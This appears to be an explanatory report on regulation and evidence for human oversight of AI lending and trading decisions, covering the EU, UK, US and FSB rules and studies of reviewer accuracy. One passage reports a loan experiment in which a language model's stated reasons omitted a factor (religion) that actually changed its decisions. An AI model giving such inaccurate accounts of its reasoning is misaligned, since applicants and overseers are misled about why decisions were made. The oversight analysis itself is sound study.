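In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an officer confirm every score. The case involved the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the details of how it was calculated secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny making a decision, while the lender would be unable to explain the score.

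The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance on the score is too much. Officers who follow the score in 990 of 1,000 files may be deferring to it, or they may have checked each file and agreed. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An officer who sees only the model's summary of the bakery's accounts probably hasn't considered all the relevant data.

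The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Lenders can now automate significant decisions on most legal grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records, but they must tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Firms must consider how far the decision relies on profiling (automated assessment of a person's characteristics), but the Act doesn't define "meaningful".

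The new Consumer Credit Directive, which EU member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a broader right. It covers credit assessments that merely involve automated processing of personal data, so the right still applies when an officer signs off on the decision. The borrower can ask for an explanation, give her view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. But the directive only protects people borrowing for private purposes, so it wouldn't cover the baker's loan for an oven, even if she borrowed in her own name.

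The EU's AI Act will add duties for the lender and for the developer of its system. It classifies systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The lender must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. The Act also mentions the danger of relying too much on the output.

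These duties will apply from 2 December 2027, after an amending law postponed them from August 2026. A system already in use by then will fall under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Even once the duties apply, the Act won't require a person to approve every loan. It requires two people to confirm a result for certain kinds of biometric identification, but has no equivalent rule for credit.

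Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days from a completed application to tell a consumer its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. "Your score was too low" is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The regulation does not require a person to review the decision. It also covers business loans, with looser rules for larger firms, so a bakery run as a company has some protection.

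The requirement for accurate reasons is hard to meet with a language model. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, adding a mention of religion changed some of the model's decisions, but religion rarely appeared in its stated reasons. A lender that copies such reasons into a refusal letter may give the applicant an inaccurate explanation.

### Limits on trades

Trading rules rely more on automatic limits than on human approval of each order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look wrong in price or size, or seem to be duplicates. People set and review the limits. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

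This suits an agent that often reverses its decisions, because every reversal that leads to an order has to pass the limits again. But the limits don't test whether a trade makes sense. An agent that replaces a tenth of its portfolio every day for no good reason could stay within all of them.

The failure of the US broker Knight Capital in August 2012 shows why regulators don't rely on staff to notice a problem. According to the SEC, the firm's software sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the underlying error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

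EU rules on algorithmic trading require the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor its orders in real time, with alerts reaching them within five seconds of the event. The firm must also be able to cancel all its open orders at once. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before it goes live or changes substantially. This authorisation also covers the algorithm's later orders, so a new assessment of a particular share doesn't require another authorisation.

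US brokers also have to supervise their staff and business under Rule 3110 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. A registered principal, a licensed supervisor, must review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. The firm can select transactions by risk and need not examine each one in detail. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggested that firms consider where an AI agent needs a human in the loop and how to track the agent's actions and decisions. This isn't a new rule, but a firm that ignored the suggestion could find it harder to show that its supervision was reasonable.

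### Approval of the model itself

Banks also review the models behind the decisions. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has applied its statement on model risk, SS1/23, since May 2024. The statement is aimed at banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a live supervisory expectation "with enforcement bite", so it has more force than ordinary guidance, although it isn't legislation.

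US supervisors used similar guidance, known as SR 11-7, from 2011. It called for "effective challenge", or criticism by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. In April 2026 the banking agencies replaced it with a revised version that excludes generative and agentic AI, though a US bank can still use the same approach for a language model.

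When a model reviews its own decisions, changing the review prompt can turn a helpful review into a harmful one, as Yang and colleagues' work on accuracy limits showed. If a bank validates only the underlying language model, a new prompt could go into use without being checked. It would be safer to validate the model, prompt and stored history together, and to repeat the validation when any of them changes materially.

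### Guidance on agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final guidance on AI, with 12 practices for financial institutions, on 15 October 2026. The most relevant is that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as reported in CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. More intensive oversight is critical in higher-risk uses. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the amount of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

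By these criteria, an agent that can pay out the bakery's loan needs closer oversight than one that only sorts its documents, even if both use the same language model. The firm still has to choose the exact triggers.

The FSB also dropped its June draft's recommendation that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". In the final version, it warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A manager who has watched a loan officer handle similar files well for a year has good reason to check her less often. The same record is weaker evidence for an agent, because its behaviour can change overnight. The FSB also warns, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent may start to behave differently, or become able to do more, once it has new tools or prompts. The bakery's agent reads new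 text before every review, so this warning is relevant even if its developer never updates the model.

The practices are not binding, but Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* (2026) notes that supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet their existing duties.

Four days after the FSB, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026), a paper on good and poor practice with 20 short case studies and no new requirements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) lists clearly defined human oversight and escalation triggers among the features the FCA found in firms that use AI responsibly. According to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA also says that senior managers should understand AI well enough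 to question its use, and that compliance, risk and audit staff should have the authority to step in.

The FCA warns that manual checks can create false comfort while the problem in the model remains, or can turn into box-ticking, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). If people repeatedly have to stop the same bad outcome, the firm should consider changing the model or how the firm uses it. For the bakery's lender, that would mean correcting how the system classifies insurance payments, as well as asking officers to look out for them.

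National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) recounts that some firms introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it, and that staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge a decision. Other firms didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. In the speech that accompanied its paper, the FCA said that agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance" (quoted in The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, 2026). This could reasonably mean that a firm should trust an agent only while the conditions it tested still hold. A test from March would then be weak evidence about the same agent in June if the agent had a new prompt and access to another database.

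The FCA also plans a framework for agentic finance that covers agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, how they carry out transactions, and who is accountable. The FCA could use the part on delegated authority to specify whether an agent allowed to approve a loan may later withdraw the approval. On 24 November 2026 the regulator added a page, *Our approach to Agentic AI*, with expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

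The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. Under them, the strength of a firm's controls, including human oversight, would depend on the AI's impact and complexity and on how much the firm relies on it. The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and the authority proposed giving firms 12 months to adapt after it publishes the final text, so firms would not have to meet the guidelines in full before 2027. The authority's SAFR framework is voluntary. Its engine checks actions, so it would run a new check if an agent reversed a decision and took a new action, but not if the agent changed its opinion without acting.

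### Whether an approval covers a later change of mind

Suppose a loan officer approves the baker's loan on Monday, the lender tells the baker, and on Thursday the model withdraws the approval without consulting anyone. Monday's approval would be weak evidence that a person took part in Thursday's refusal. The UK test concerns human involvement in taking the decision, and the officer had no part in the decision to withdraw the loan. Article 22 of the GDPR supports the same reading, but neither text covers a sequence of decisions, so a court might disagree.

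The law does much less to regulate changes that stay inside the lender's system. If the model approves on Monday, declines on Tuesday and approves again on Wednesday, but the baker hears only Friday's result, that result is probably the only one with an effect serious enough to give her these rights. The changes might be strong evidence that the case was borderline, but neither law requires the lender to send it to a person for that reason.

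| Rule or guidance | Does a reversal need a person's approval? | Must the firm keep earlier versions? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not stated, but the applicant can often ask for human intervention | Not stated |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Not stated, but the applicant can ask for human intervention | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | No, but a person must be able to override the system | Automatic logs of events, usually for at least six months |
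| US Regulation B | No, but a refusal or withdrawal of credit requires notice | Information used in the evaluation, for 25 months, or 12 for small businesses |
| US market access rule | No, but new orders must pass the automatic limits | Other rules cover records of orders |
| FSB practices | Depends on the triggers the firm sets | Firms should document how they use AI |

Regulation B probably comes closest to requiring a lender to keep the model's earlier decisions. It covers written or recorded information that the lender used to evaluate an application. If the model read its notes from Monday to Wednesday during Thursday's review, those notes were arguably part of that information. The argument would be weaker for a blind review, which wouldn't have used them. The AI Act requires logs of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it doesn't explicitly require logging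 each answer and its reasons.

An applicant in the EU might still learn about the reviews. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that merely giving her a complex formula would not be enough. If a lender evaluates a file five times and uses only the last result, that is arguably part of the procedure, and the lender could hardly explain it without a record of all five. The lender also needs a date for deleting this record, because the GDPR doesn't allow firms to keep personal data longer than necessary.

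The AI Act requires developers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. This requirement applies to systems that continue to learn after their release. A model that rereads its own notes can repeat a mistake without any change to the model itself, so it isn't clear that the requirement covers the bakery's system.

The EU's Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014 sets the clearest limit on reversing a lending decision. Once a lender has signed a mortgage with a consumer, it may not cancel or change the agreement to her disadvantage because it assessed her creditworthiness incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. A model's later finding that the approval was a mistake, however strong, doesn't let the lender undo the mortgage. The directive doesn't cover business loans like the one for the bakery's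 oven, but it is a good basis for an internal rule that only new facts, not a new reading of old ones, can reopen a signed loan.

### The argument over cost and speed

The main arguments against requiring more human review are that it costs money and slows agents down. Firms can make both arguments without opposing guidance itself. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for banks and securities firms, welcomed the consultation in its July 2026 response to the FSB's draft and expressed appreciation for the FSB's leadership (GFMA, 2026).

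The cost argument is strong when applied to human approval of every re-evaluation. Suppose a lender's model re-evaluates 1,000 files a day and changes its decision on 40 of them. At $25 per human review, checking every file would cost $25,000 a day, while checking only the reversals would cost $1,000. But checking only the reversals would miss the bakery's misread insurance payment, because the model never reverses that approval. The lender would still need its trigger for large deposits.

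Human review is harder to reconcile with speed. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents in 2026 that can run for hours without supervision, though its chief analytics officer said that longer-running agents weren't yet secure enough for corporate use. An agent that had to stop for approval every few minutes would lose much of its benefit. The FSB's draft suggested having AI monitor AI where human oversight reaches its limits, which helps only to the extent that the two models don't make the same errors. The FSB also acknowledges that avoiding AI has risks, such as weaker detection of cyber threats.

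Speed is another reason for the rules. The FSB warned in its draft that the risks can "materialise at great speed", and that an agent might stray from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can intervene, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. Knight's losses built up too quickly for many committees to have met. People can still set limits on amounts and actions in advance and have software enforce them, as the market access rule requires. The agent can then work quickly within those limits, and only what goes beyond them needs human approval.

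Regulators may have to revisit this balance soon. A survey by the FCA and the Bank of England found that 86% of UK financial firms now use AI. The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, concluded in July 2026 that the existing UK framework was broadly suitable for now. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) raises the question of whether that conclusion will hold when there is no longer a human in the loop.

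Human review can usually protect a loan more easily than a trade. The bakery has already waited from Monday to Friday, so an hour's delay before the lender withdraws an approval would do it little harm, while a mistaken withdrawal could leave it without the oven. Objections about cost and speed are therefore much weaker against a rule that a person must confirm any reversal that hurts a customer. The lender could still let the model stop a suspicious payment immediately, as long as a person decides soon afterwards whether to release it.

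## How well human reviewers catch errors

A loan officer who reviews a model's decisions can fix wrong ones but can also overturn correct ones, as a model can when it reviews itself. Suppose a lender's model makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, and officers review them all. If the officers fix 60% of the wrong decisions (120) but overturn 3% of the 9,800 correct ones (294), the number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 374.

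These officers catch most of the errors and leave 97% of the correct decisions alone. But, as with a model's own reviews, when a system is accurate, reviewers see many more correct decisions than errors, here 49 to one. Only 29% of the 414 decisions the officers change needed changing. To avoid adding more errors than they fix, they would have to overturn no more than 1.2% of the correct decisions.

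Review can still save money if the errors it catches cost much more than the ones it introduces. Suppose the decisions are payments, a wrong payment loses $5,000, and blocking a legitimate one costs $200. The 120 repairs then save $600,000, while the 294 mistaken reversals cost $58,800. After paying $25 for each of the 10,000 reviews, the lender is $291,200 better off, although it makes nearly twice as many errors as it would without review. Even if reviews were free, the errors officers catch would have to be at least 2.45 times as costly as the ones they introduce for the lender to break even.

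The lender can also reduce the number of errors by choosing which files the officers see. If triggers pick out 1,000 files that contain 120 of the 200 errors, the officers fix 72 errors and wrongly reverse 26 correct decisions, leaving 154 errors. Alternatively, officers could read all 10,000 files and have a colleague check the 414 changes they propose. If both people must agree to a change and their mistakes are independent, they fix 72 errors and wrongly reverse only 9 correct decisions, leaving 137 errors. Real officers make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would probably be higher.

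### Lenders who can overrule a model

The 60% and 3% are invented, and real rates depend heavily on what the reviewer knows. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 firms that sell goods on credit. The firms used a platform whose model scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. Half of the firms received a new slider that let them raise or lower the model's limit, while the other half saw only the model's figures.

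The firms with the slider departed further from the model, and their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the other group's customers. But all of the improvement in credit risk came from private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. The slider made no measurable difference for other customers. When several suppliers competed for the same customer, firms with the slider took on worse credit risks but won more orders, so some of those apparent mistakes may have been deliberate. The experiment was short and concerned trade credit, and its results may not carry over to bank loans.

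At a lender in China, a conventional machine-learning model recommends whether to lend, how much and at what rate. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the profit on 18,490 loans with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. Their draft is inconsistent about whether the officers increased profit overall. Its introduction reports an average gain, but one set of results shows an average loss of 0.5% of the amount lent, although the officers improved on the AI in 52% of cases.

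The draft's findings are more consistent about when officers helped. Officers did better when their notes contained facts the AI lacked, such as a son's offer to help with the repayments or the explanation for a lawsuit. They did worse, by about 1% of the amount lent, when they came from the same hometown as the borrower, and they also did worse when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues and were under pressure to catch up. The data cover only loans the officers approved, so they can't show how many good borrowers the officers turned away.

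Bankers who had no more information than an AI did not measurably improve on its accuracy. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), 27 bankers at a large German savings bank each assessed ten past personal loans. They saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, a neural network that had predicted defaults with 73% accuracy in tests. Each banker made a recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating, and then made a final recommendation, with a chance to earn ten euros for a correct one. The final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. On average, they were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

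People don't necessarily do better on difficult cases either. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, compared human underwriters with an algorithm that made decisions by itself. It reports that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters' results got much worse on risky and complex ones. Those are the files a lender is most likely to send to an officer, which makes sense if she can find out something the model can't, for example by calling the bakery about the insurance payment.

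*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to do better than both when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when people were less accurate. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

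Most of these experiments predate today's language models. As models improve, more tasks will presumably resemble the hotel reviews, unless the reviewer has information the AI lacks. Vaccaro and colleagues' choice of comparison also matters to lenders. People and AI together usually did better than people alone, so a lender that compares its new process only with its old human one may conclude that the officers are improving the AI's decisions when they are making them worse.

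### Reviewing biased recommendations

The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people, and the researchers already knew their repayments in a money game or their scores on an arithmetic task. Some participants decided alone, while others received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

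Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as much as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. But participants didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

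Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, and report no automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. But the participants still absorbed some of the AI's bias while rejecting much of its useful advice, so a lender can't treat a low rate of agreement with the AI as evidence that reviewers are filtering out its mistakes.

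People tended to follow biased recommendations in two hiring experiments. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes one at the University of Washington, in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and controlled how racially biased they were, and the participants' choices mirrored that bias. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) reports that participants in the other experiment followed biased recommendations 70% of the time when the candidates were comparable. Only 8 of 294 participants noticed the gender bias.

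The reviewers probably could not have noticed the bias. If two candidates are equally good, choosing the one the AI prefers is never a mistake, so the bias appears only over many choices. A loan officer who reads one file at a time has the same problem. To find this kind of error, the lender has to compare approval rates for similar applicants from different groups.

### Why reviewers miss errors

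A reviewer has less reason to pay attention when the system is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who assessed 44 résumés with the help of AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and made less accurate assessments than those with a weaker one. A catch rate measured with last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's if the new model is better. This isn't a reason for a lender to buy a worse model, because a good model deciding alone may make fewer errors than a poor one corrected by an alert person.

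People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even when they are trying to find them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered pictures for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a loan file is different from searching a picture, but errors are also rare in the files the lender's officers review, at one file in 50. A trigger that sends them a higher proportion of files with errors may therefore raise the share of errors they catch, as well as save them time.

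An AI's explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch its errors. Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no clear benefit from explanations across the experiments they collected. An explanation helps a reviewer only if she can check it against other information. "The applicant has comfortable cash flow" sounds reasonable for almost any approved loan. "14,000 euros of free cash, including 3,000 received on 12 March" gives her an entry to look up.

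Some evidence from lending supports this. In Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, a field experiment at an Asian microloan company, human evaluators made better decisions when they received both a large amount of information about the applicant and the machine's explanation. The combination led them to rethink their first impressions and reduced gender bias. Loan officers in another field experiment by Lu and colleagues made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

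Encouragement helps less when reviewers have no time to act on it. An officer with 150 files and seven and a half hours has three minutes for each. If it takes ten minutes to open the bakery's bank statements and find the insurance payment, she will have to rely on the model's summary for most files. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says reviewers in the examples he has examined often had many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025). Tiredness adds to the problem. The officers in the study by Chen and colleagues contributed less during the busiest hours and around public holidays.

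Even an attentive reviewer may be bad at combining her own judgment with the model's. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions, background information about the patient, or both. The background information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen, although both came partly from the same image. A loan officer makes the second mistake if she reads the model's summary of a bakery's loan application, forms a good impression, and then counts the model's approval as independent confirmation.

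### Showing the reviewer the model's own checks

By Friday, the bakery's file contains an approval and four reviews that uphold it. Software could present this to the officer as "checked four times, no problems found". That would be true but would probably make her more confident than it should.

How much four successful checks should reassure the officer depends on how often a wrong decision would pass them. Suppose 2% of approvals are wrong, each check upholds a correct approval 98% of the time, and each upholds a wrong one 95% of the time because the model tends to repeat its misreading. All four checks then uphold 92% of the correct approvals and 81% of the wrong ones, so passing them lowers the chance that an approval is wrong only from 2.0% to 1.8%. If the officer assumes that each check catches 60% of errors, as a careful colleague might, she will estimate that chance at about 0.06%,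 some 30 times too low.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers from models including GPT-3.5, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A record of self-checks adds length and is also presented as evidence, so it could raise reviewers' confidence even more. But this is an inference from a study of single answers, and a reviewer such as a loan officer who has seen the model's checks fail may learn to discount them.

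A lender can test how seeing the record of self-checks affects its own officers. It could give them all the same past files with known errors, include the record for half of the officers, and compare how many errors each group finds. Before it has run this test, it would be safer to hide the checks until each officer has recorded her own view. She should still learn of any disagreement among the checks, since that is a sign of a borderline case.

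### The case that oversight legitimises bad systems

Requiring human review may do harm if reviewers miss many errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He objects that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies assume. He also argues that if officials and the public wrongly believe a person will catch the mistakes, a government can adopt a flawed algorithm more easily, and nobody has to fix it. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the person who signed off.

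The savings bank's customers provide some support for the second objection. In the second part of their study, Yang and colleagues let customers invest in ten of the loans, with advice from either the AI alone or a banker who had used the AI. Both sets of advice were right about seven of the ten loans, but customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier loans. A further online experiment suggested that this was because the banker's involvement made them more comfortable with the advice, not because they expected it to be better.

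The customers benefited in this case because the advice was better than their own judgment. But their comfort came from the banker's presence and would presumably be just as strong if the advice were bad. Green describes this danger, although he was writing about public agencies rather than banks.

In the studies where human review helped, the reviewers knew something the model didn't. Costello and colleagues found gains for companies with little public information, the Chinese loan officers did better when they learned about a borrower's family or lawsuits, and the radiologists benefited from background information. These results show that people can improve an algorithm's decisions, but not that an officer can do so with the model's summary and three minutes. Many oversight rules would require little more than that.

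Green's proposed remedy also leaves room for human review, despite his criticism of it. He wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm, and to present evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the system. A lender could take the steps that precede public review without any new law. It would test its officers on its own files before relying on them, and if they missed the misread insurance payments, it would correct the model or the data rather than require another officer to sign off.

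### Measuring whether review works

A test of human reviewers needs to measure at least two things, how many wrong decisions they catch and how many correct ones they overturn, because it is easy to improve one result by making the other worse. For example, a loan officer who declines every application catches every wrong approval but also overturns every correct one.

| Measure | Calculation | In the 10,000-decision example |
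|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Wrong decisions corrected / all wrong decisions | 120 / 200 = 60% |
| Wrongful override rate | Correct decisions overturned / all correct decisions | 294 / 9,800 = 3% |
| Share of changes that were right | Wrong decisions corrected / all decisions changed | 120 / 414 = 29% |

The catch rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody knows how many errors the officers missed. The lender can estimate it by planting errors. It takes past files, adds realistic mistakes, such as counting a one-off payment as regular income, and mixes the files in with the officers' normal work, using software to prevent any of them from leading to a payment. If officers find 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 46% and 74%. If they find 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53% to 67%. The lender should base the planted errors on mistakes its system has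 made, since obvious ones would make the officers look better than they are.

The lender should test for wrongful overrides in a similar way, using files whose decisions experienced staff have already confirmed as correct. A small sample can miss the problem, since officers who overturn 3% of correct decisions have a 5% chance of getting through 100 such files without a mistake. The lender should also have someone else check a sample of the officers' real changes, because later repayments can't show whether a refusal was right.

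Review time is easy to record but harder to interpret. Many eight-second approvals are a warning sign, because eight seconds isn't enough to read a bank statement. But a long review may only mean that the officer took a break. Recording which documents she opened helps, as does comparing the time she spent on planted errors she found with the time she spent on those she missed. Breaking the results down by hour and workload can show whether she misses more errors when she is tired or rushed.

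On a sample of files, the officer should also record her decision before she sees the model's, as the savings bank's bankers did. If she does this for 500 files, the lender can count how often the model's answer led her to correct a mistake and how often it led her to abandon a correct decision. It can also compare her first decisions with the model's to see which are more accurate, and on which kinds of file. This takes longer than an ordinary review because she can't start from the model's summary, so few lenders would want to do it for every loan.

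The lender's choice of measure will affect how officers work. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to judge its officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. Chen and colleagues found that officers then made better use of what they learned in interviews, and that personal ties and similar pressures did less damage. But the effects of fatigue got worse, perhaps because each decision now took more effort. A lender that starts planting errors and measuring how many its officers catch should therefore also give them fewer files.

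Some reviews will change almost nothing. Wei You Pan argues in The Business Times that a bank may still need such a review for audit or accountability, provided it can explain which risk the review controls. The bank shouldn't then assume in its calculations that the review catches 60% of errors.
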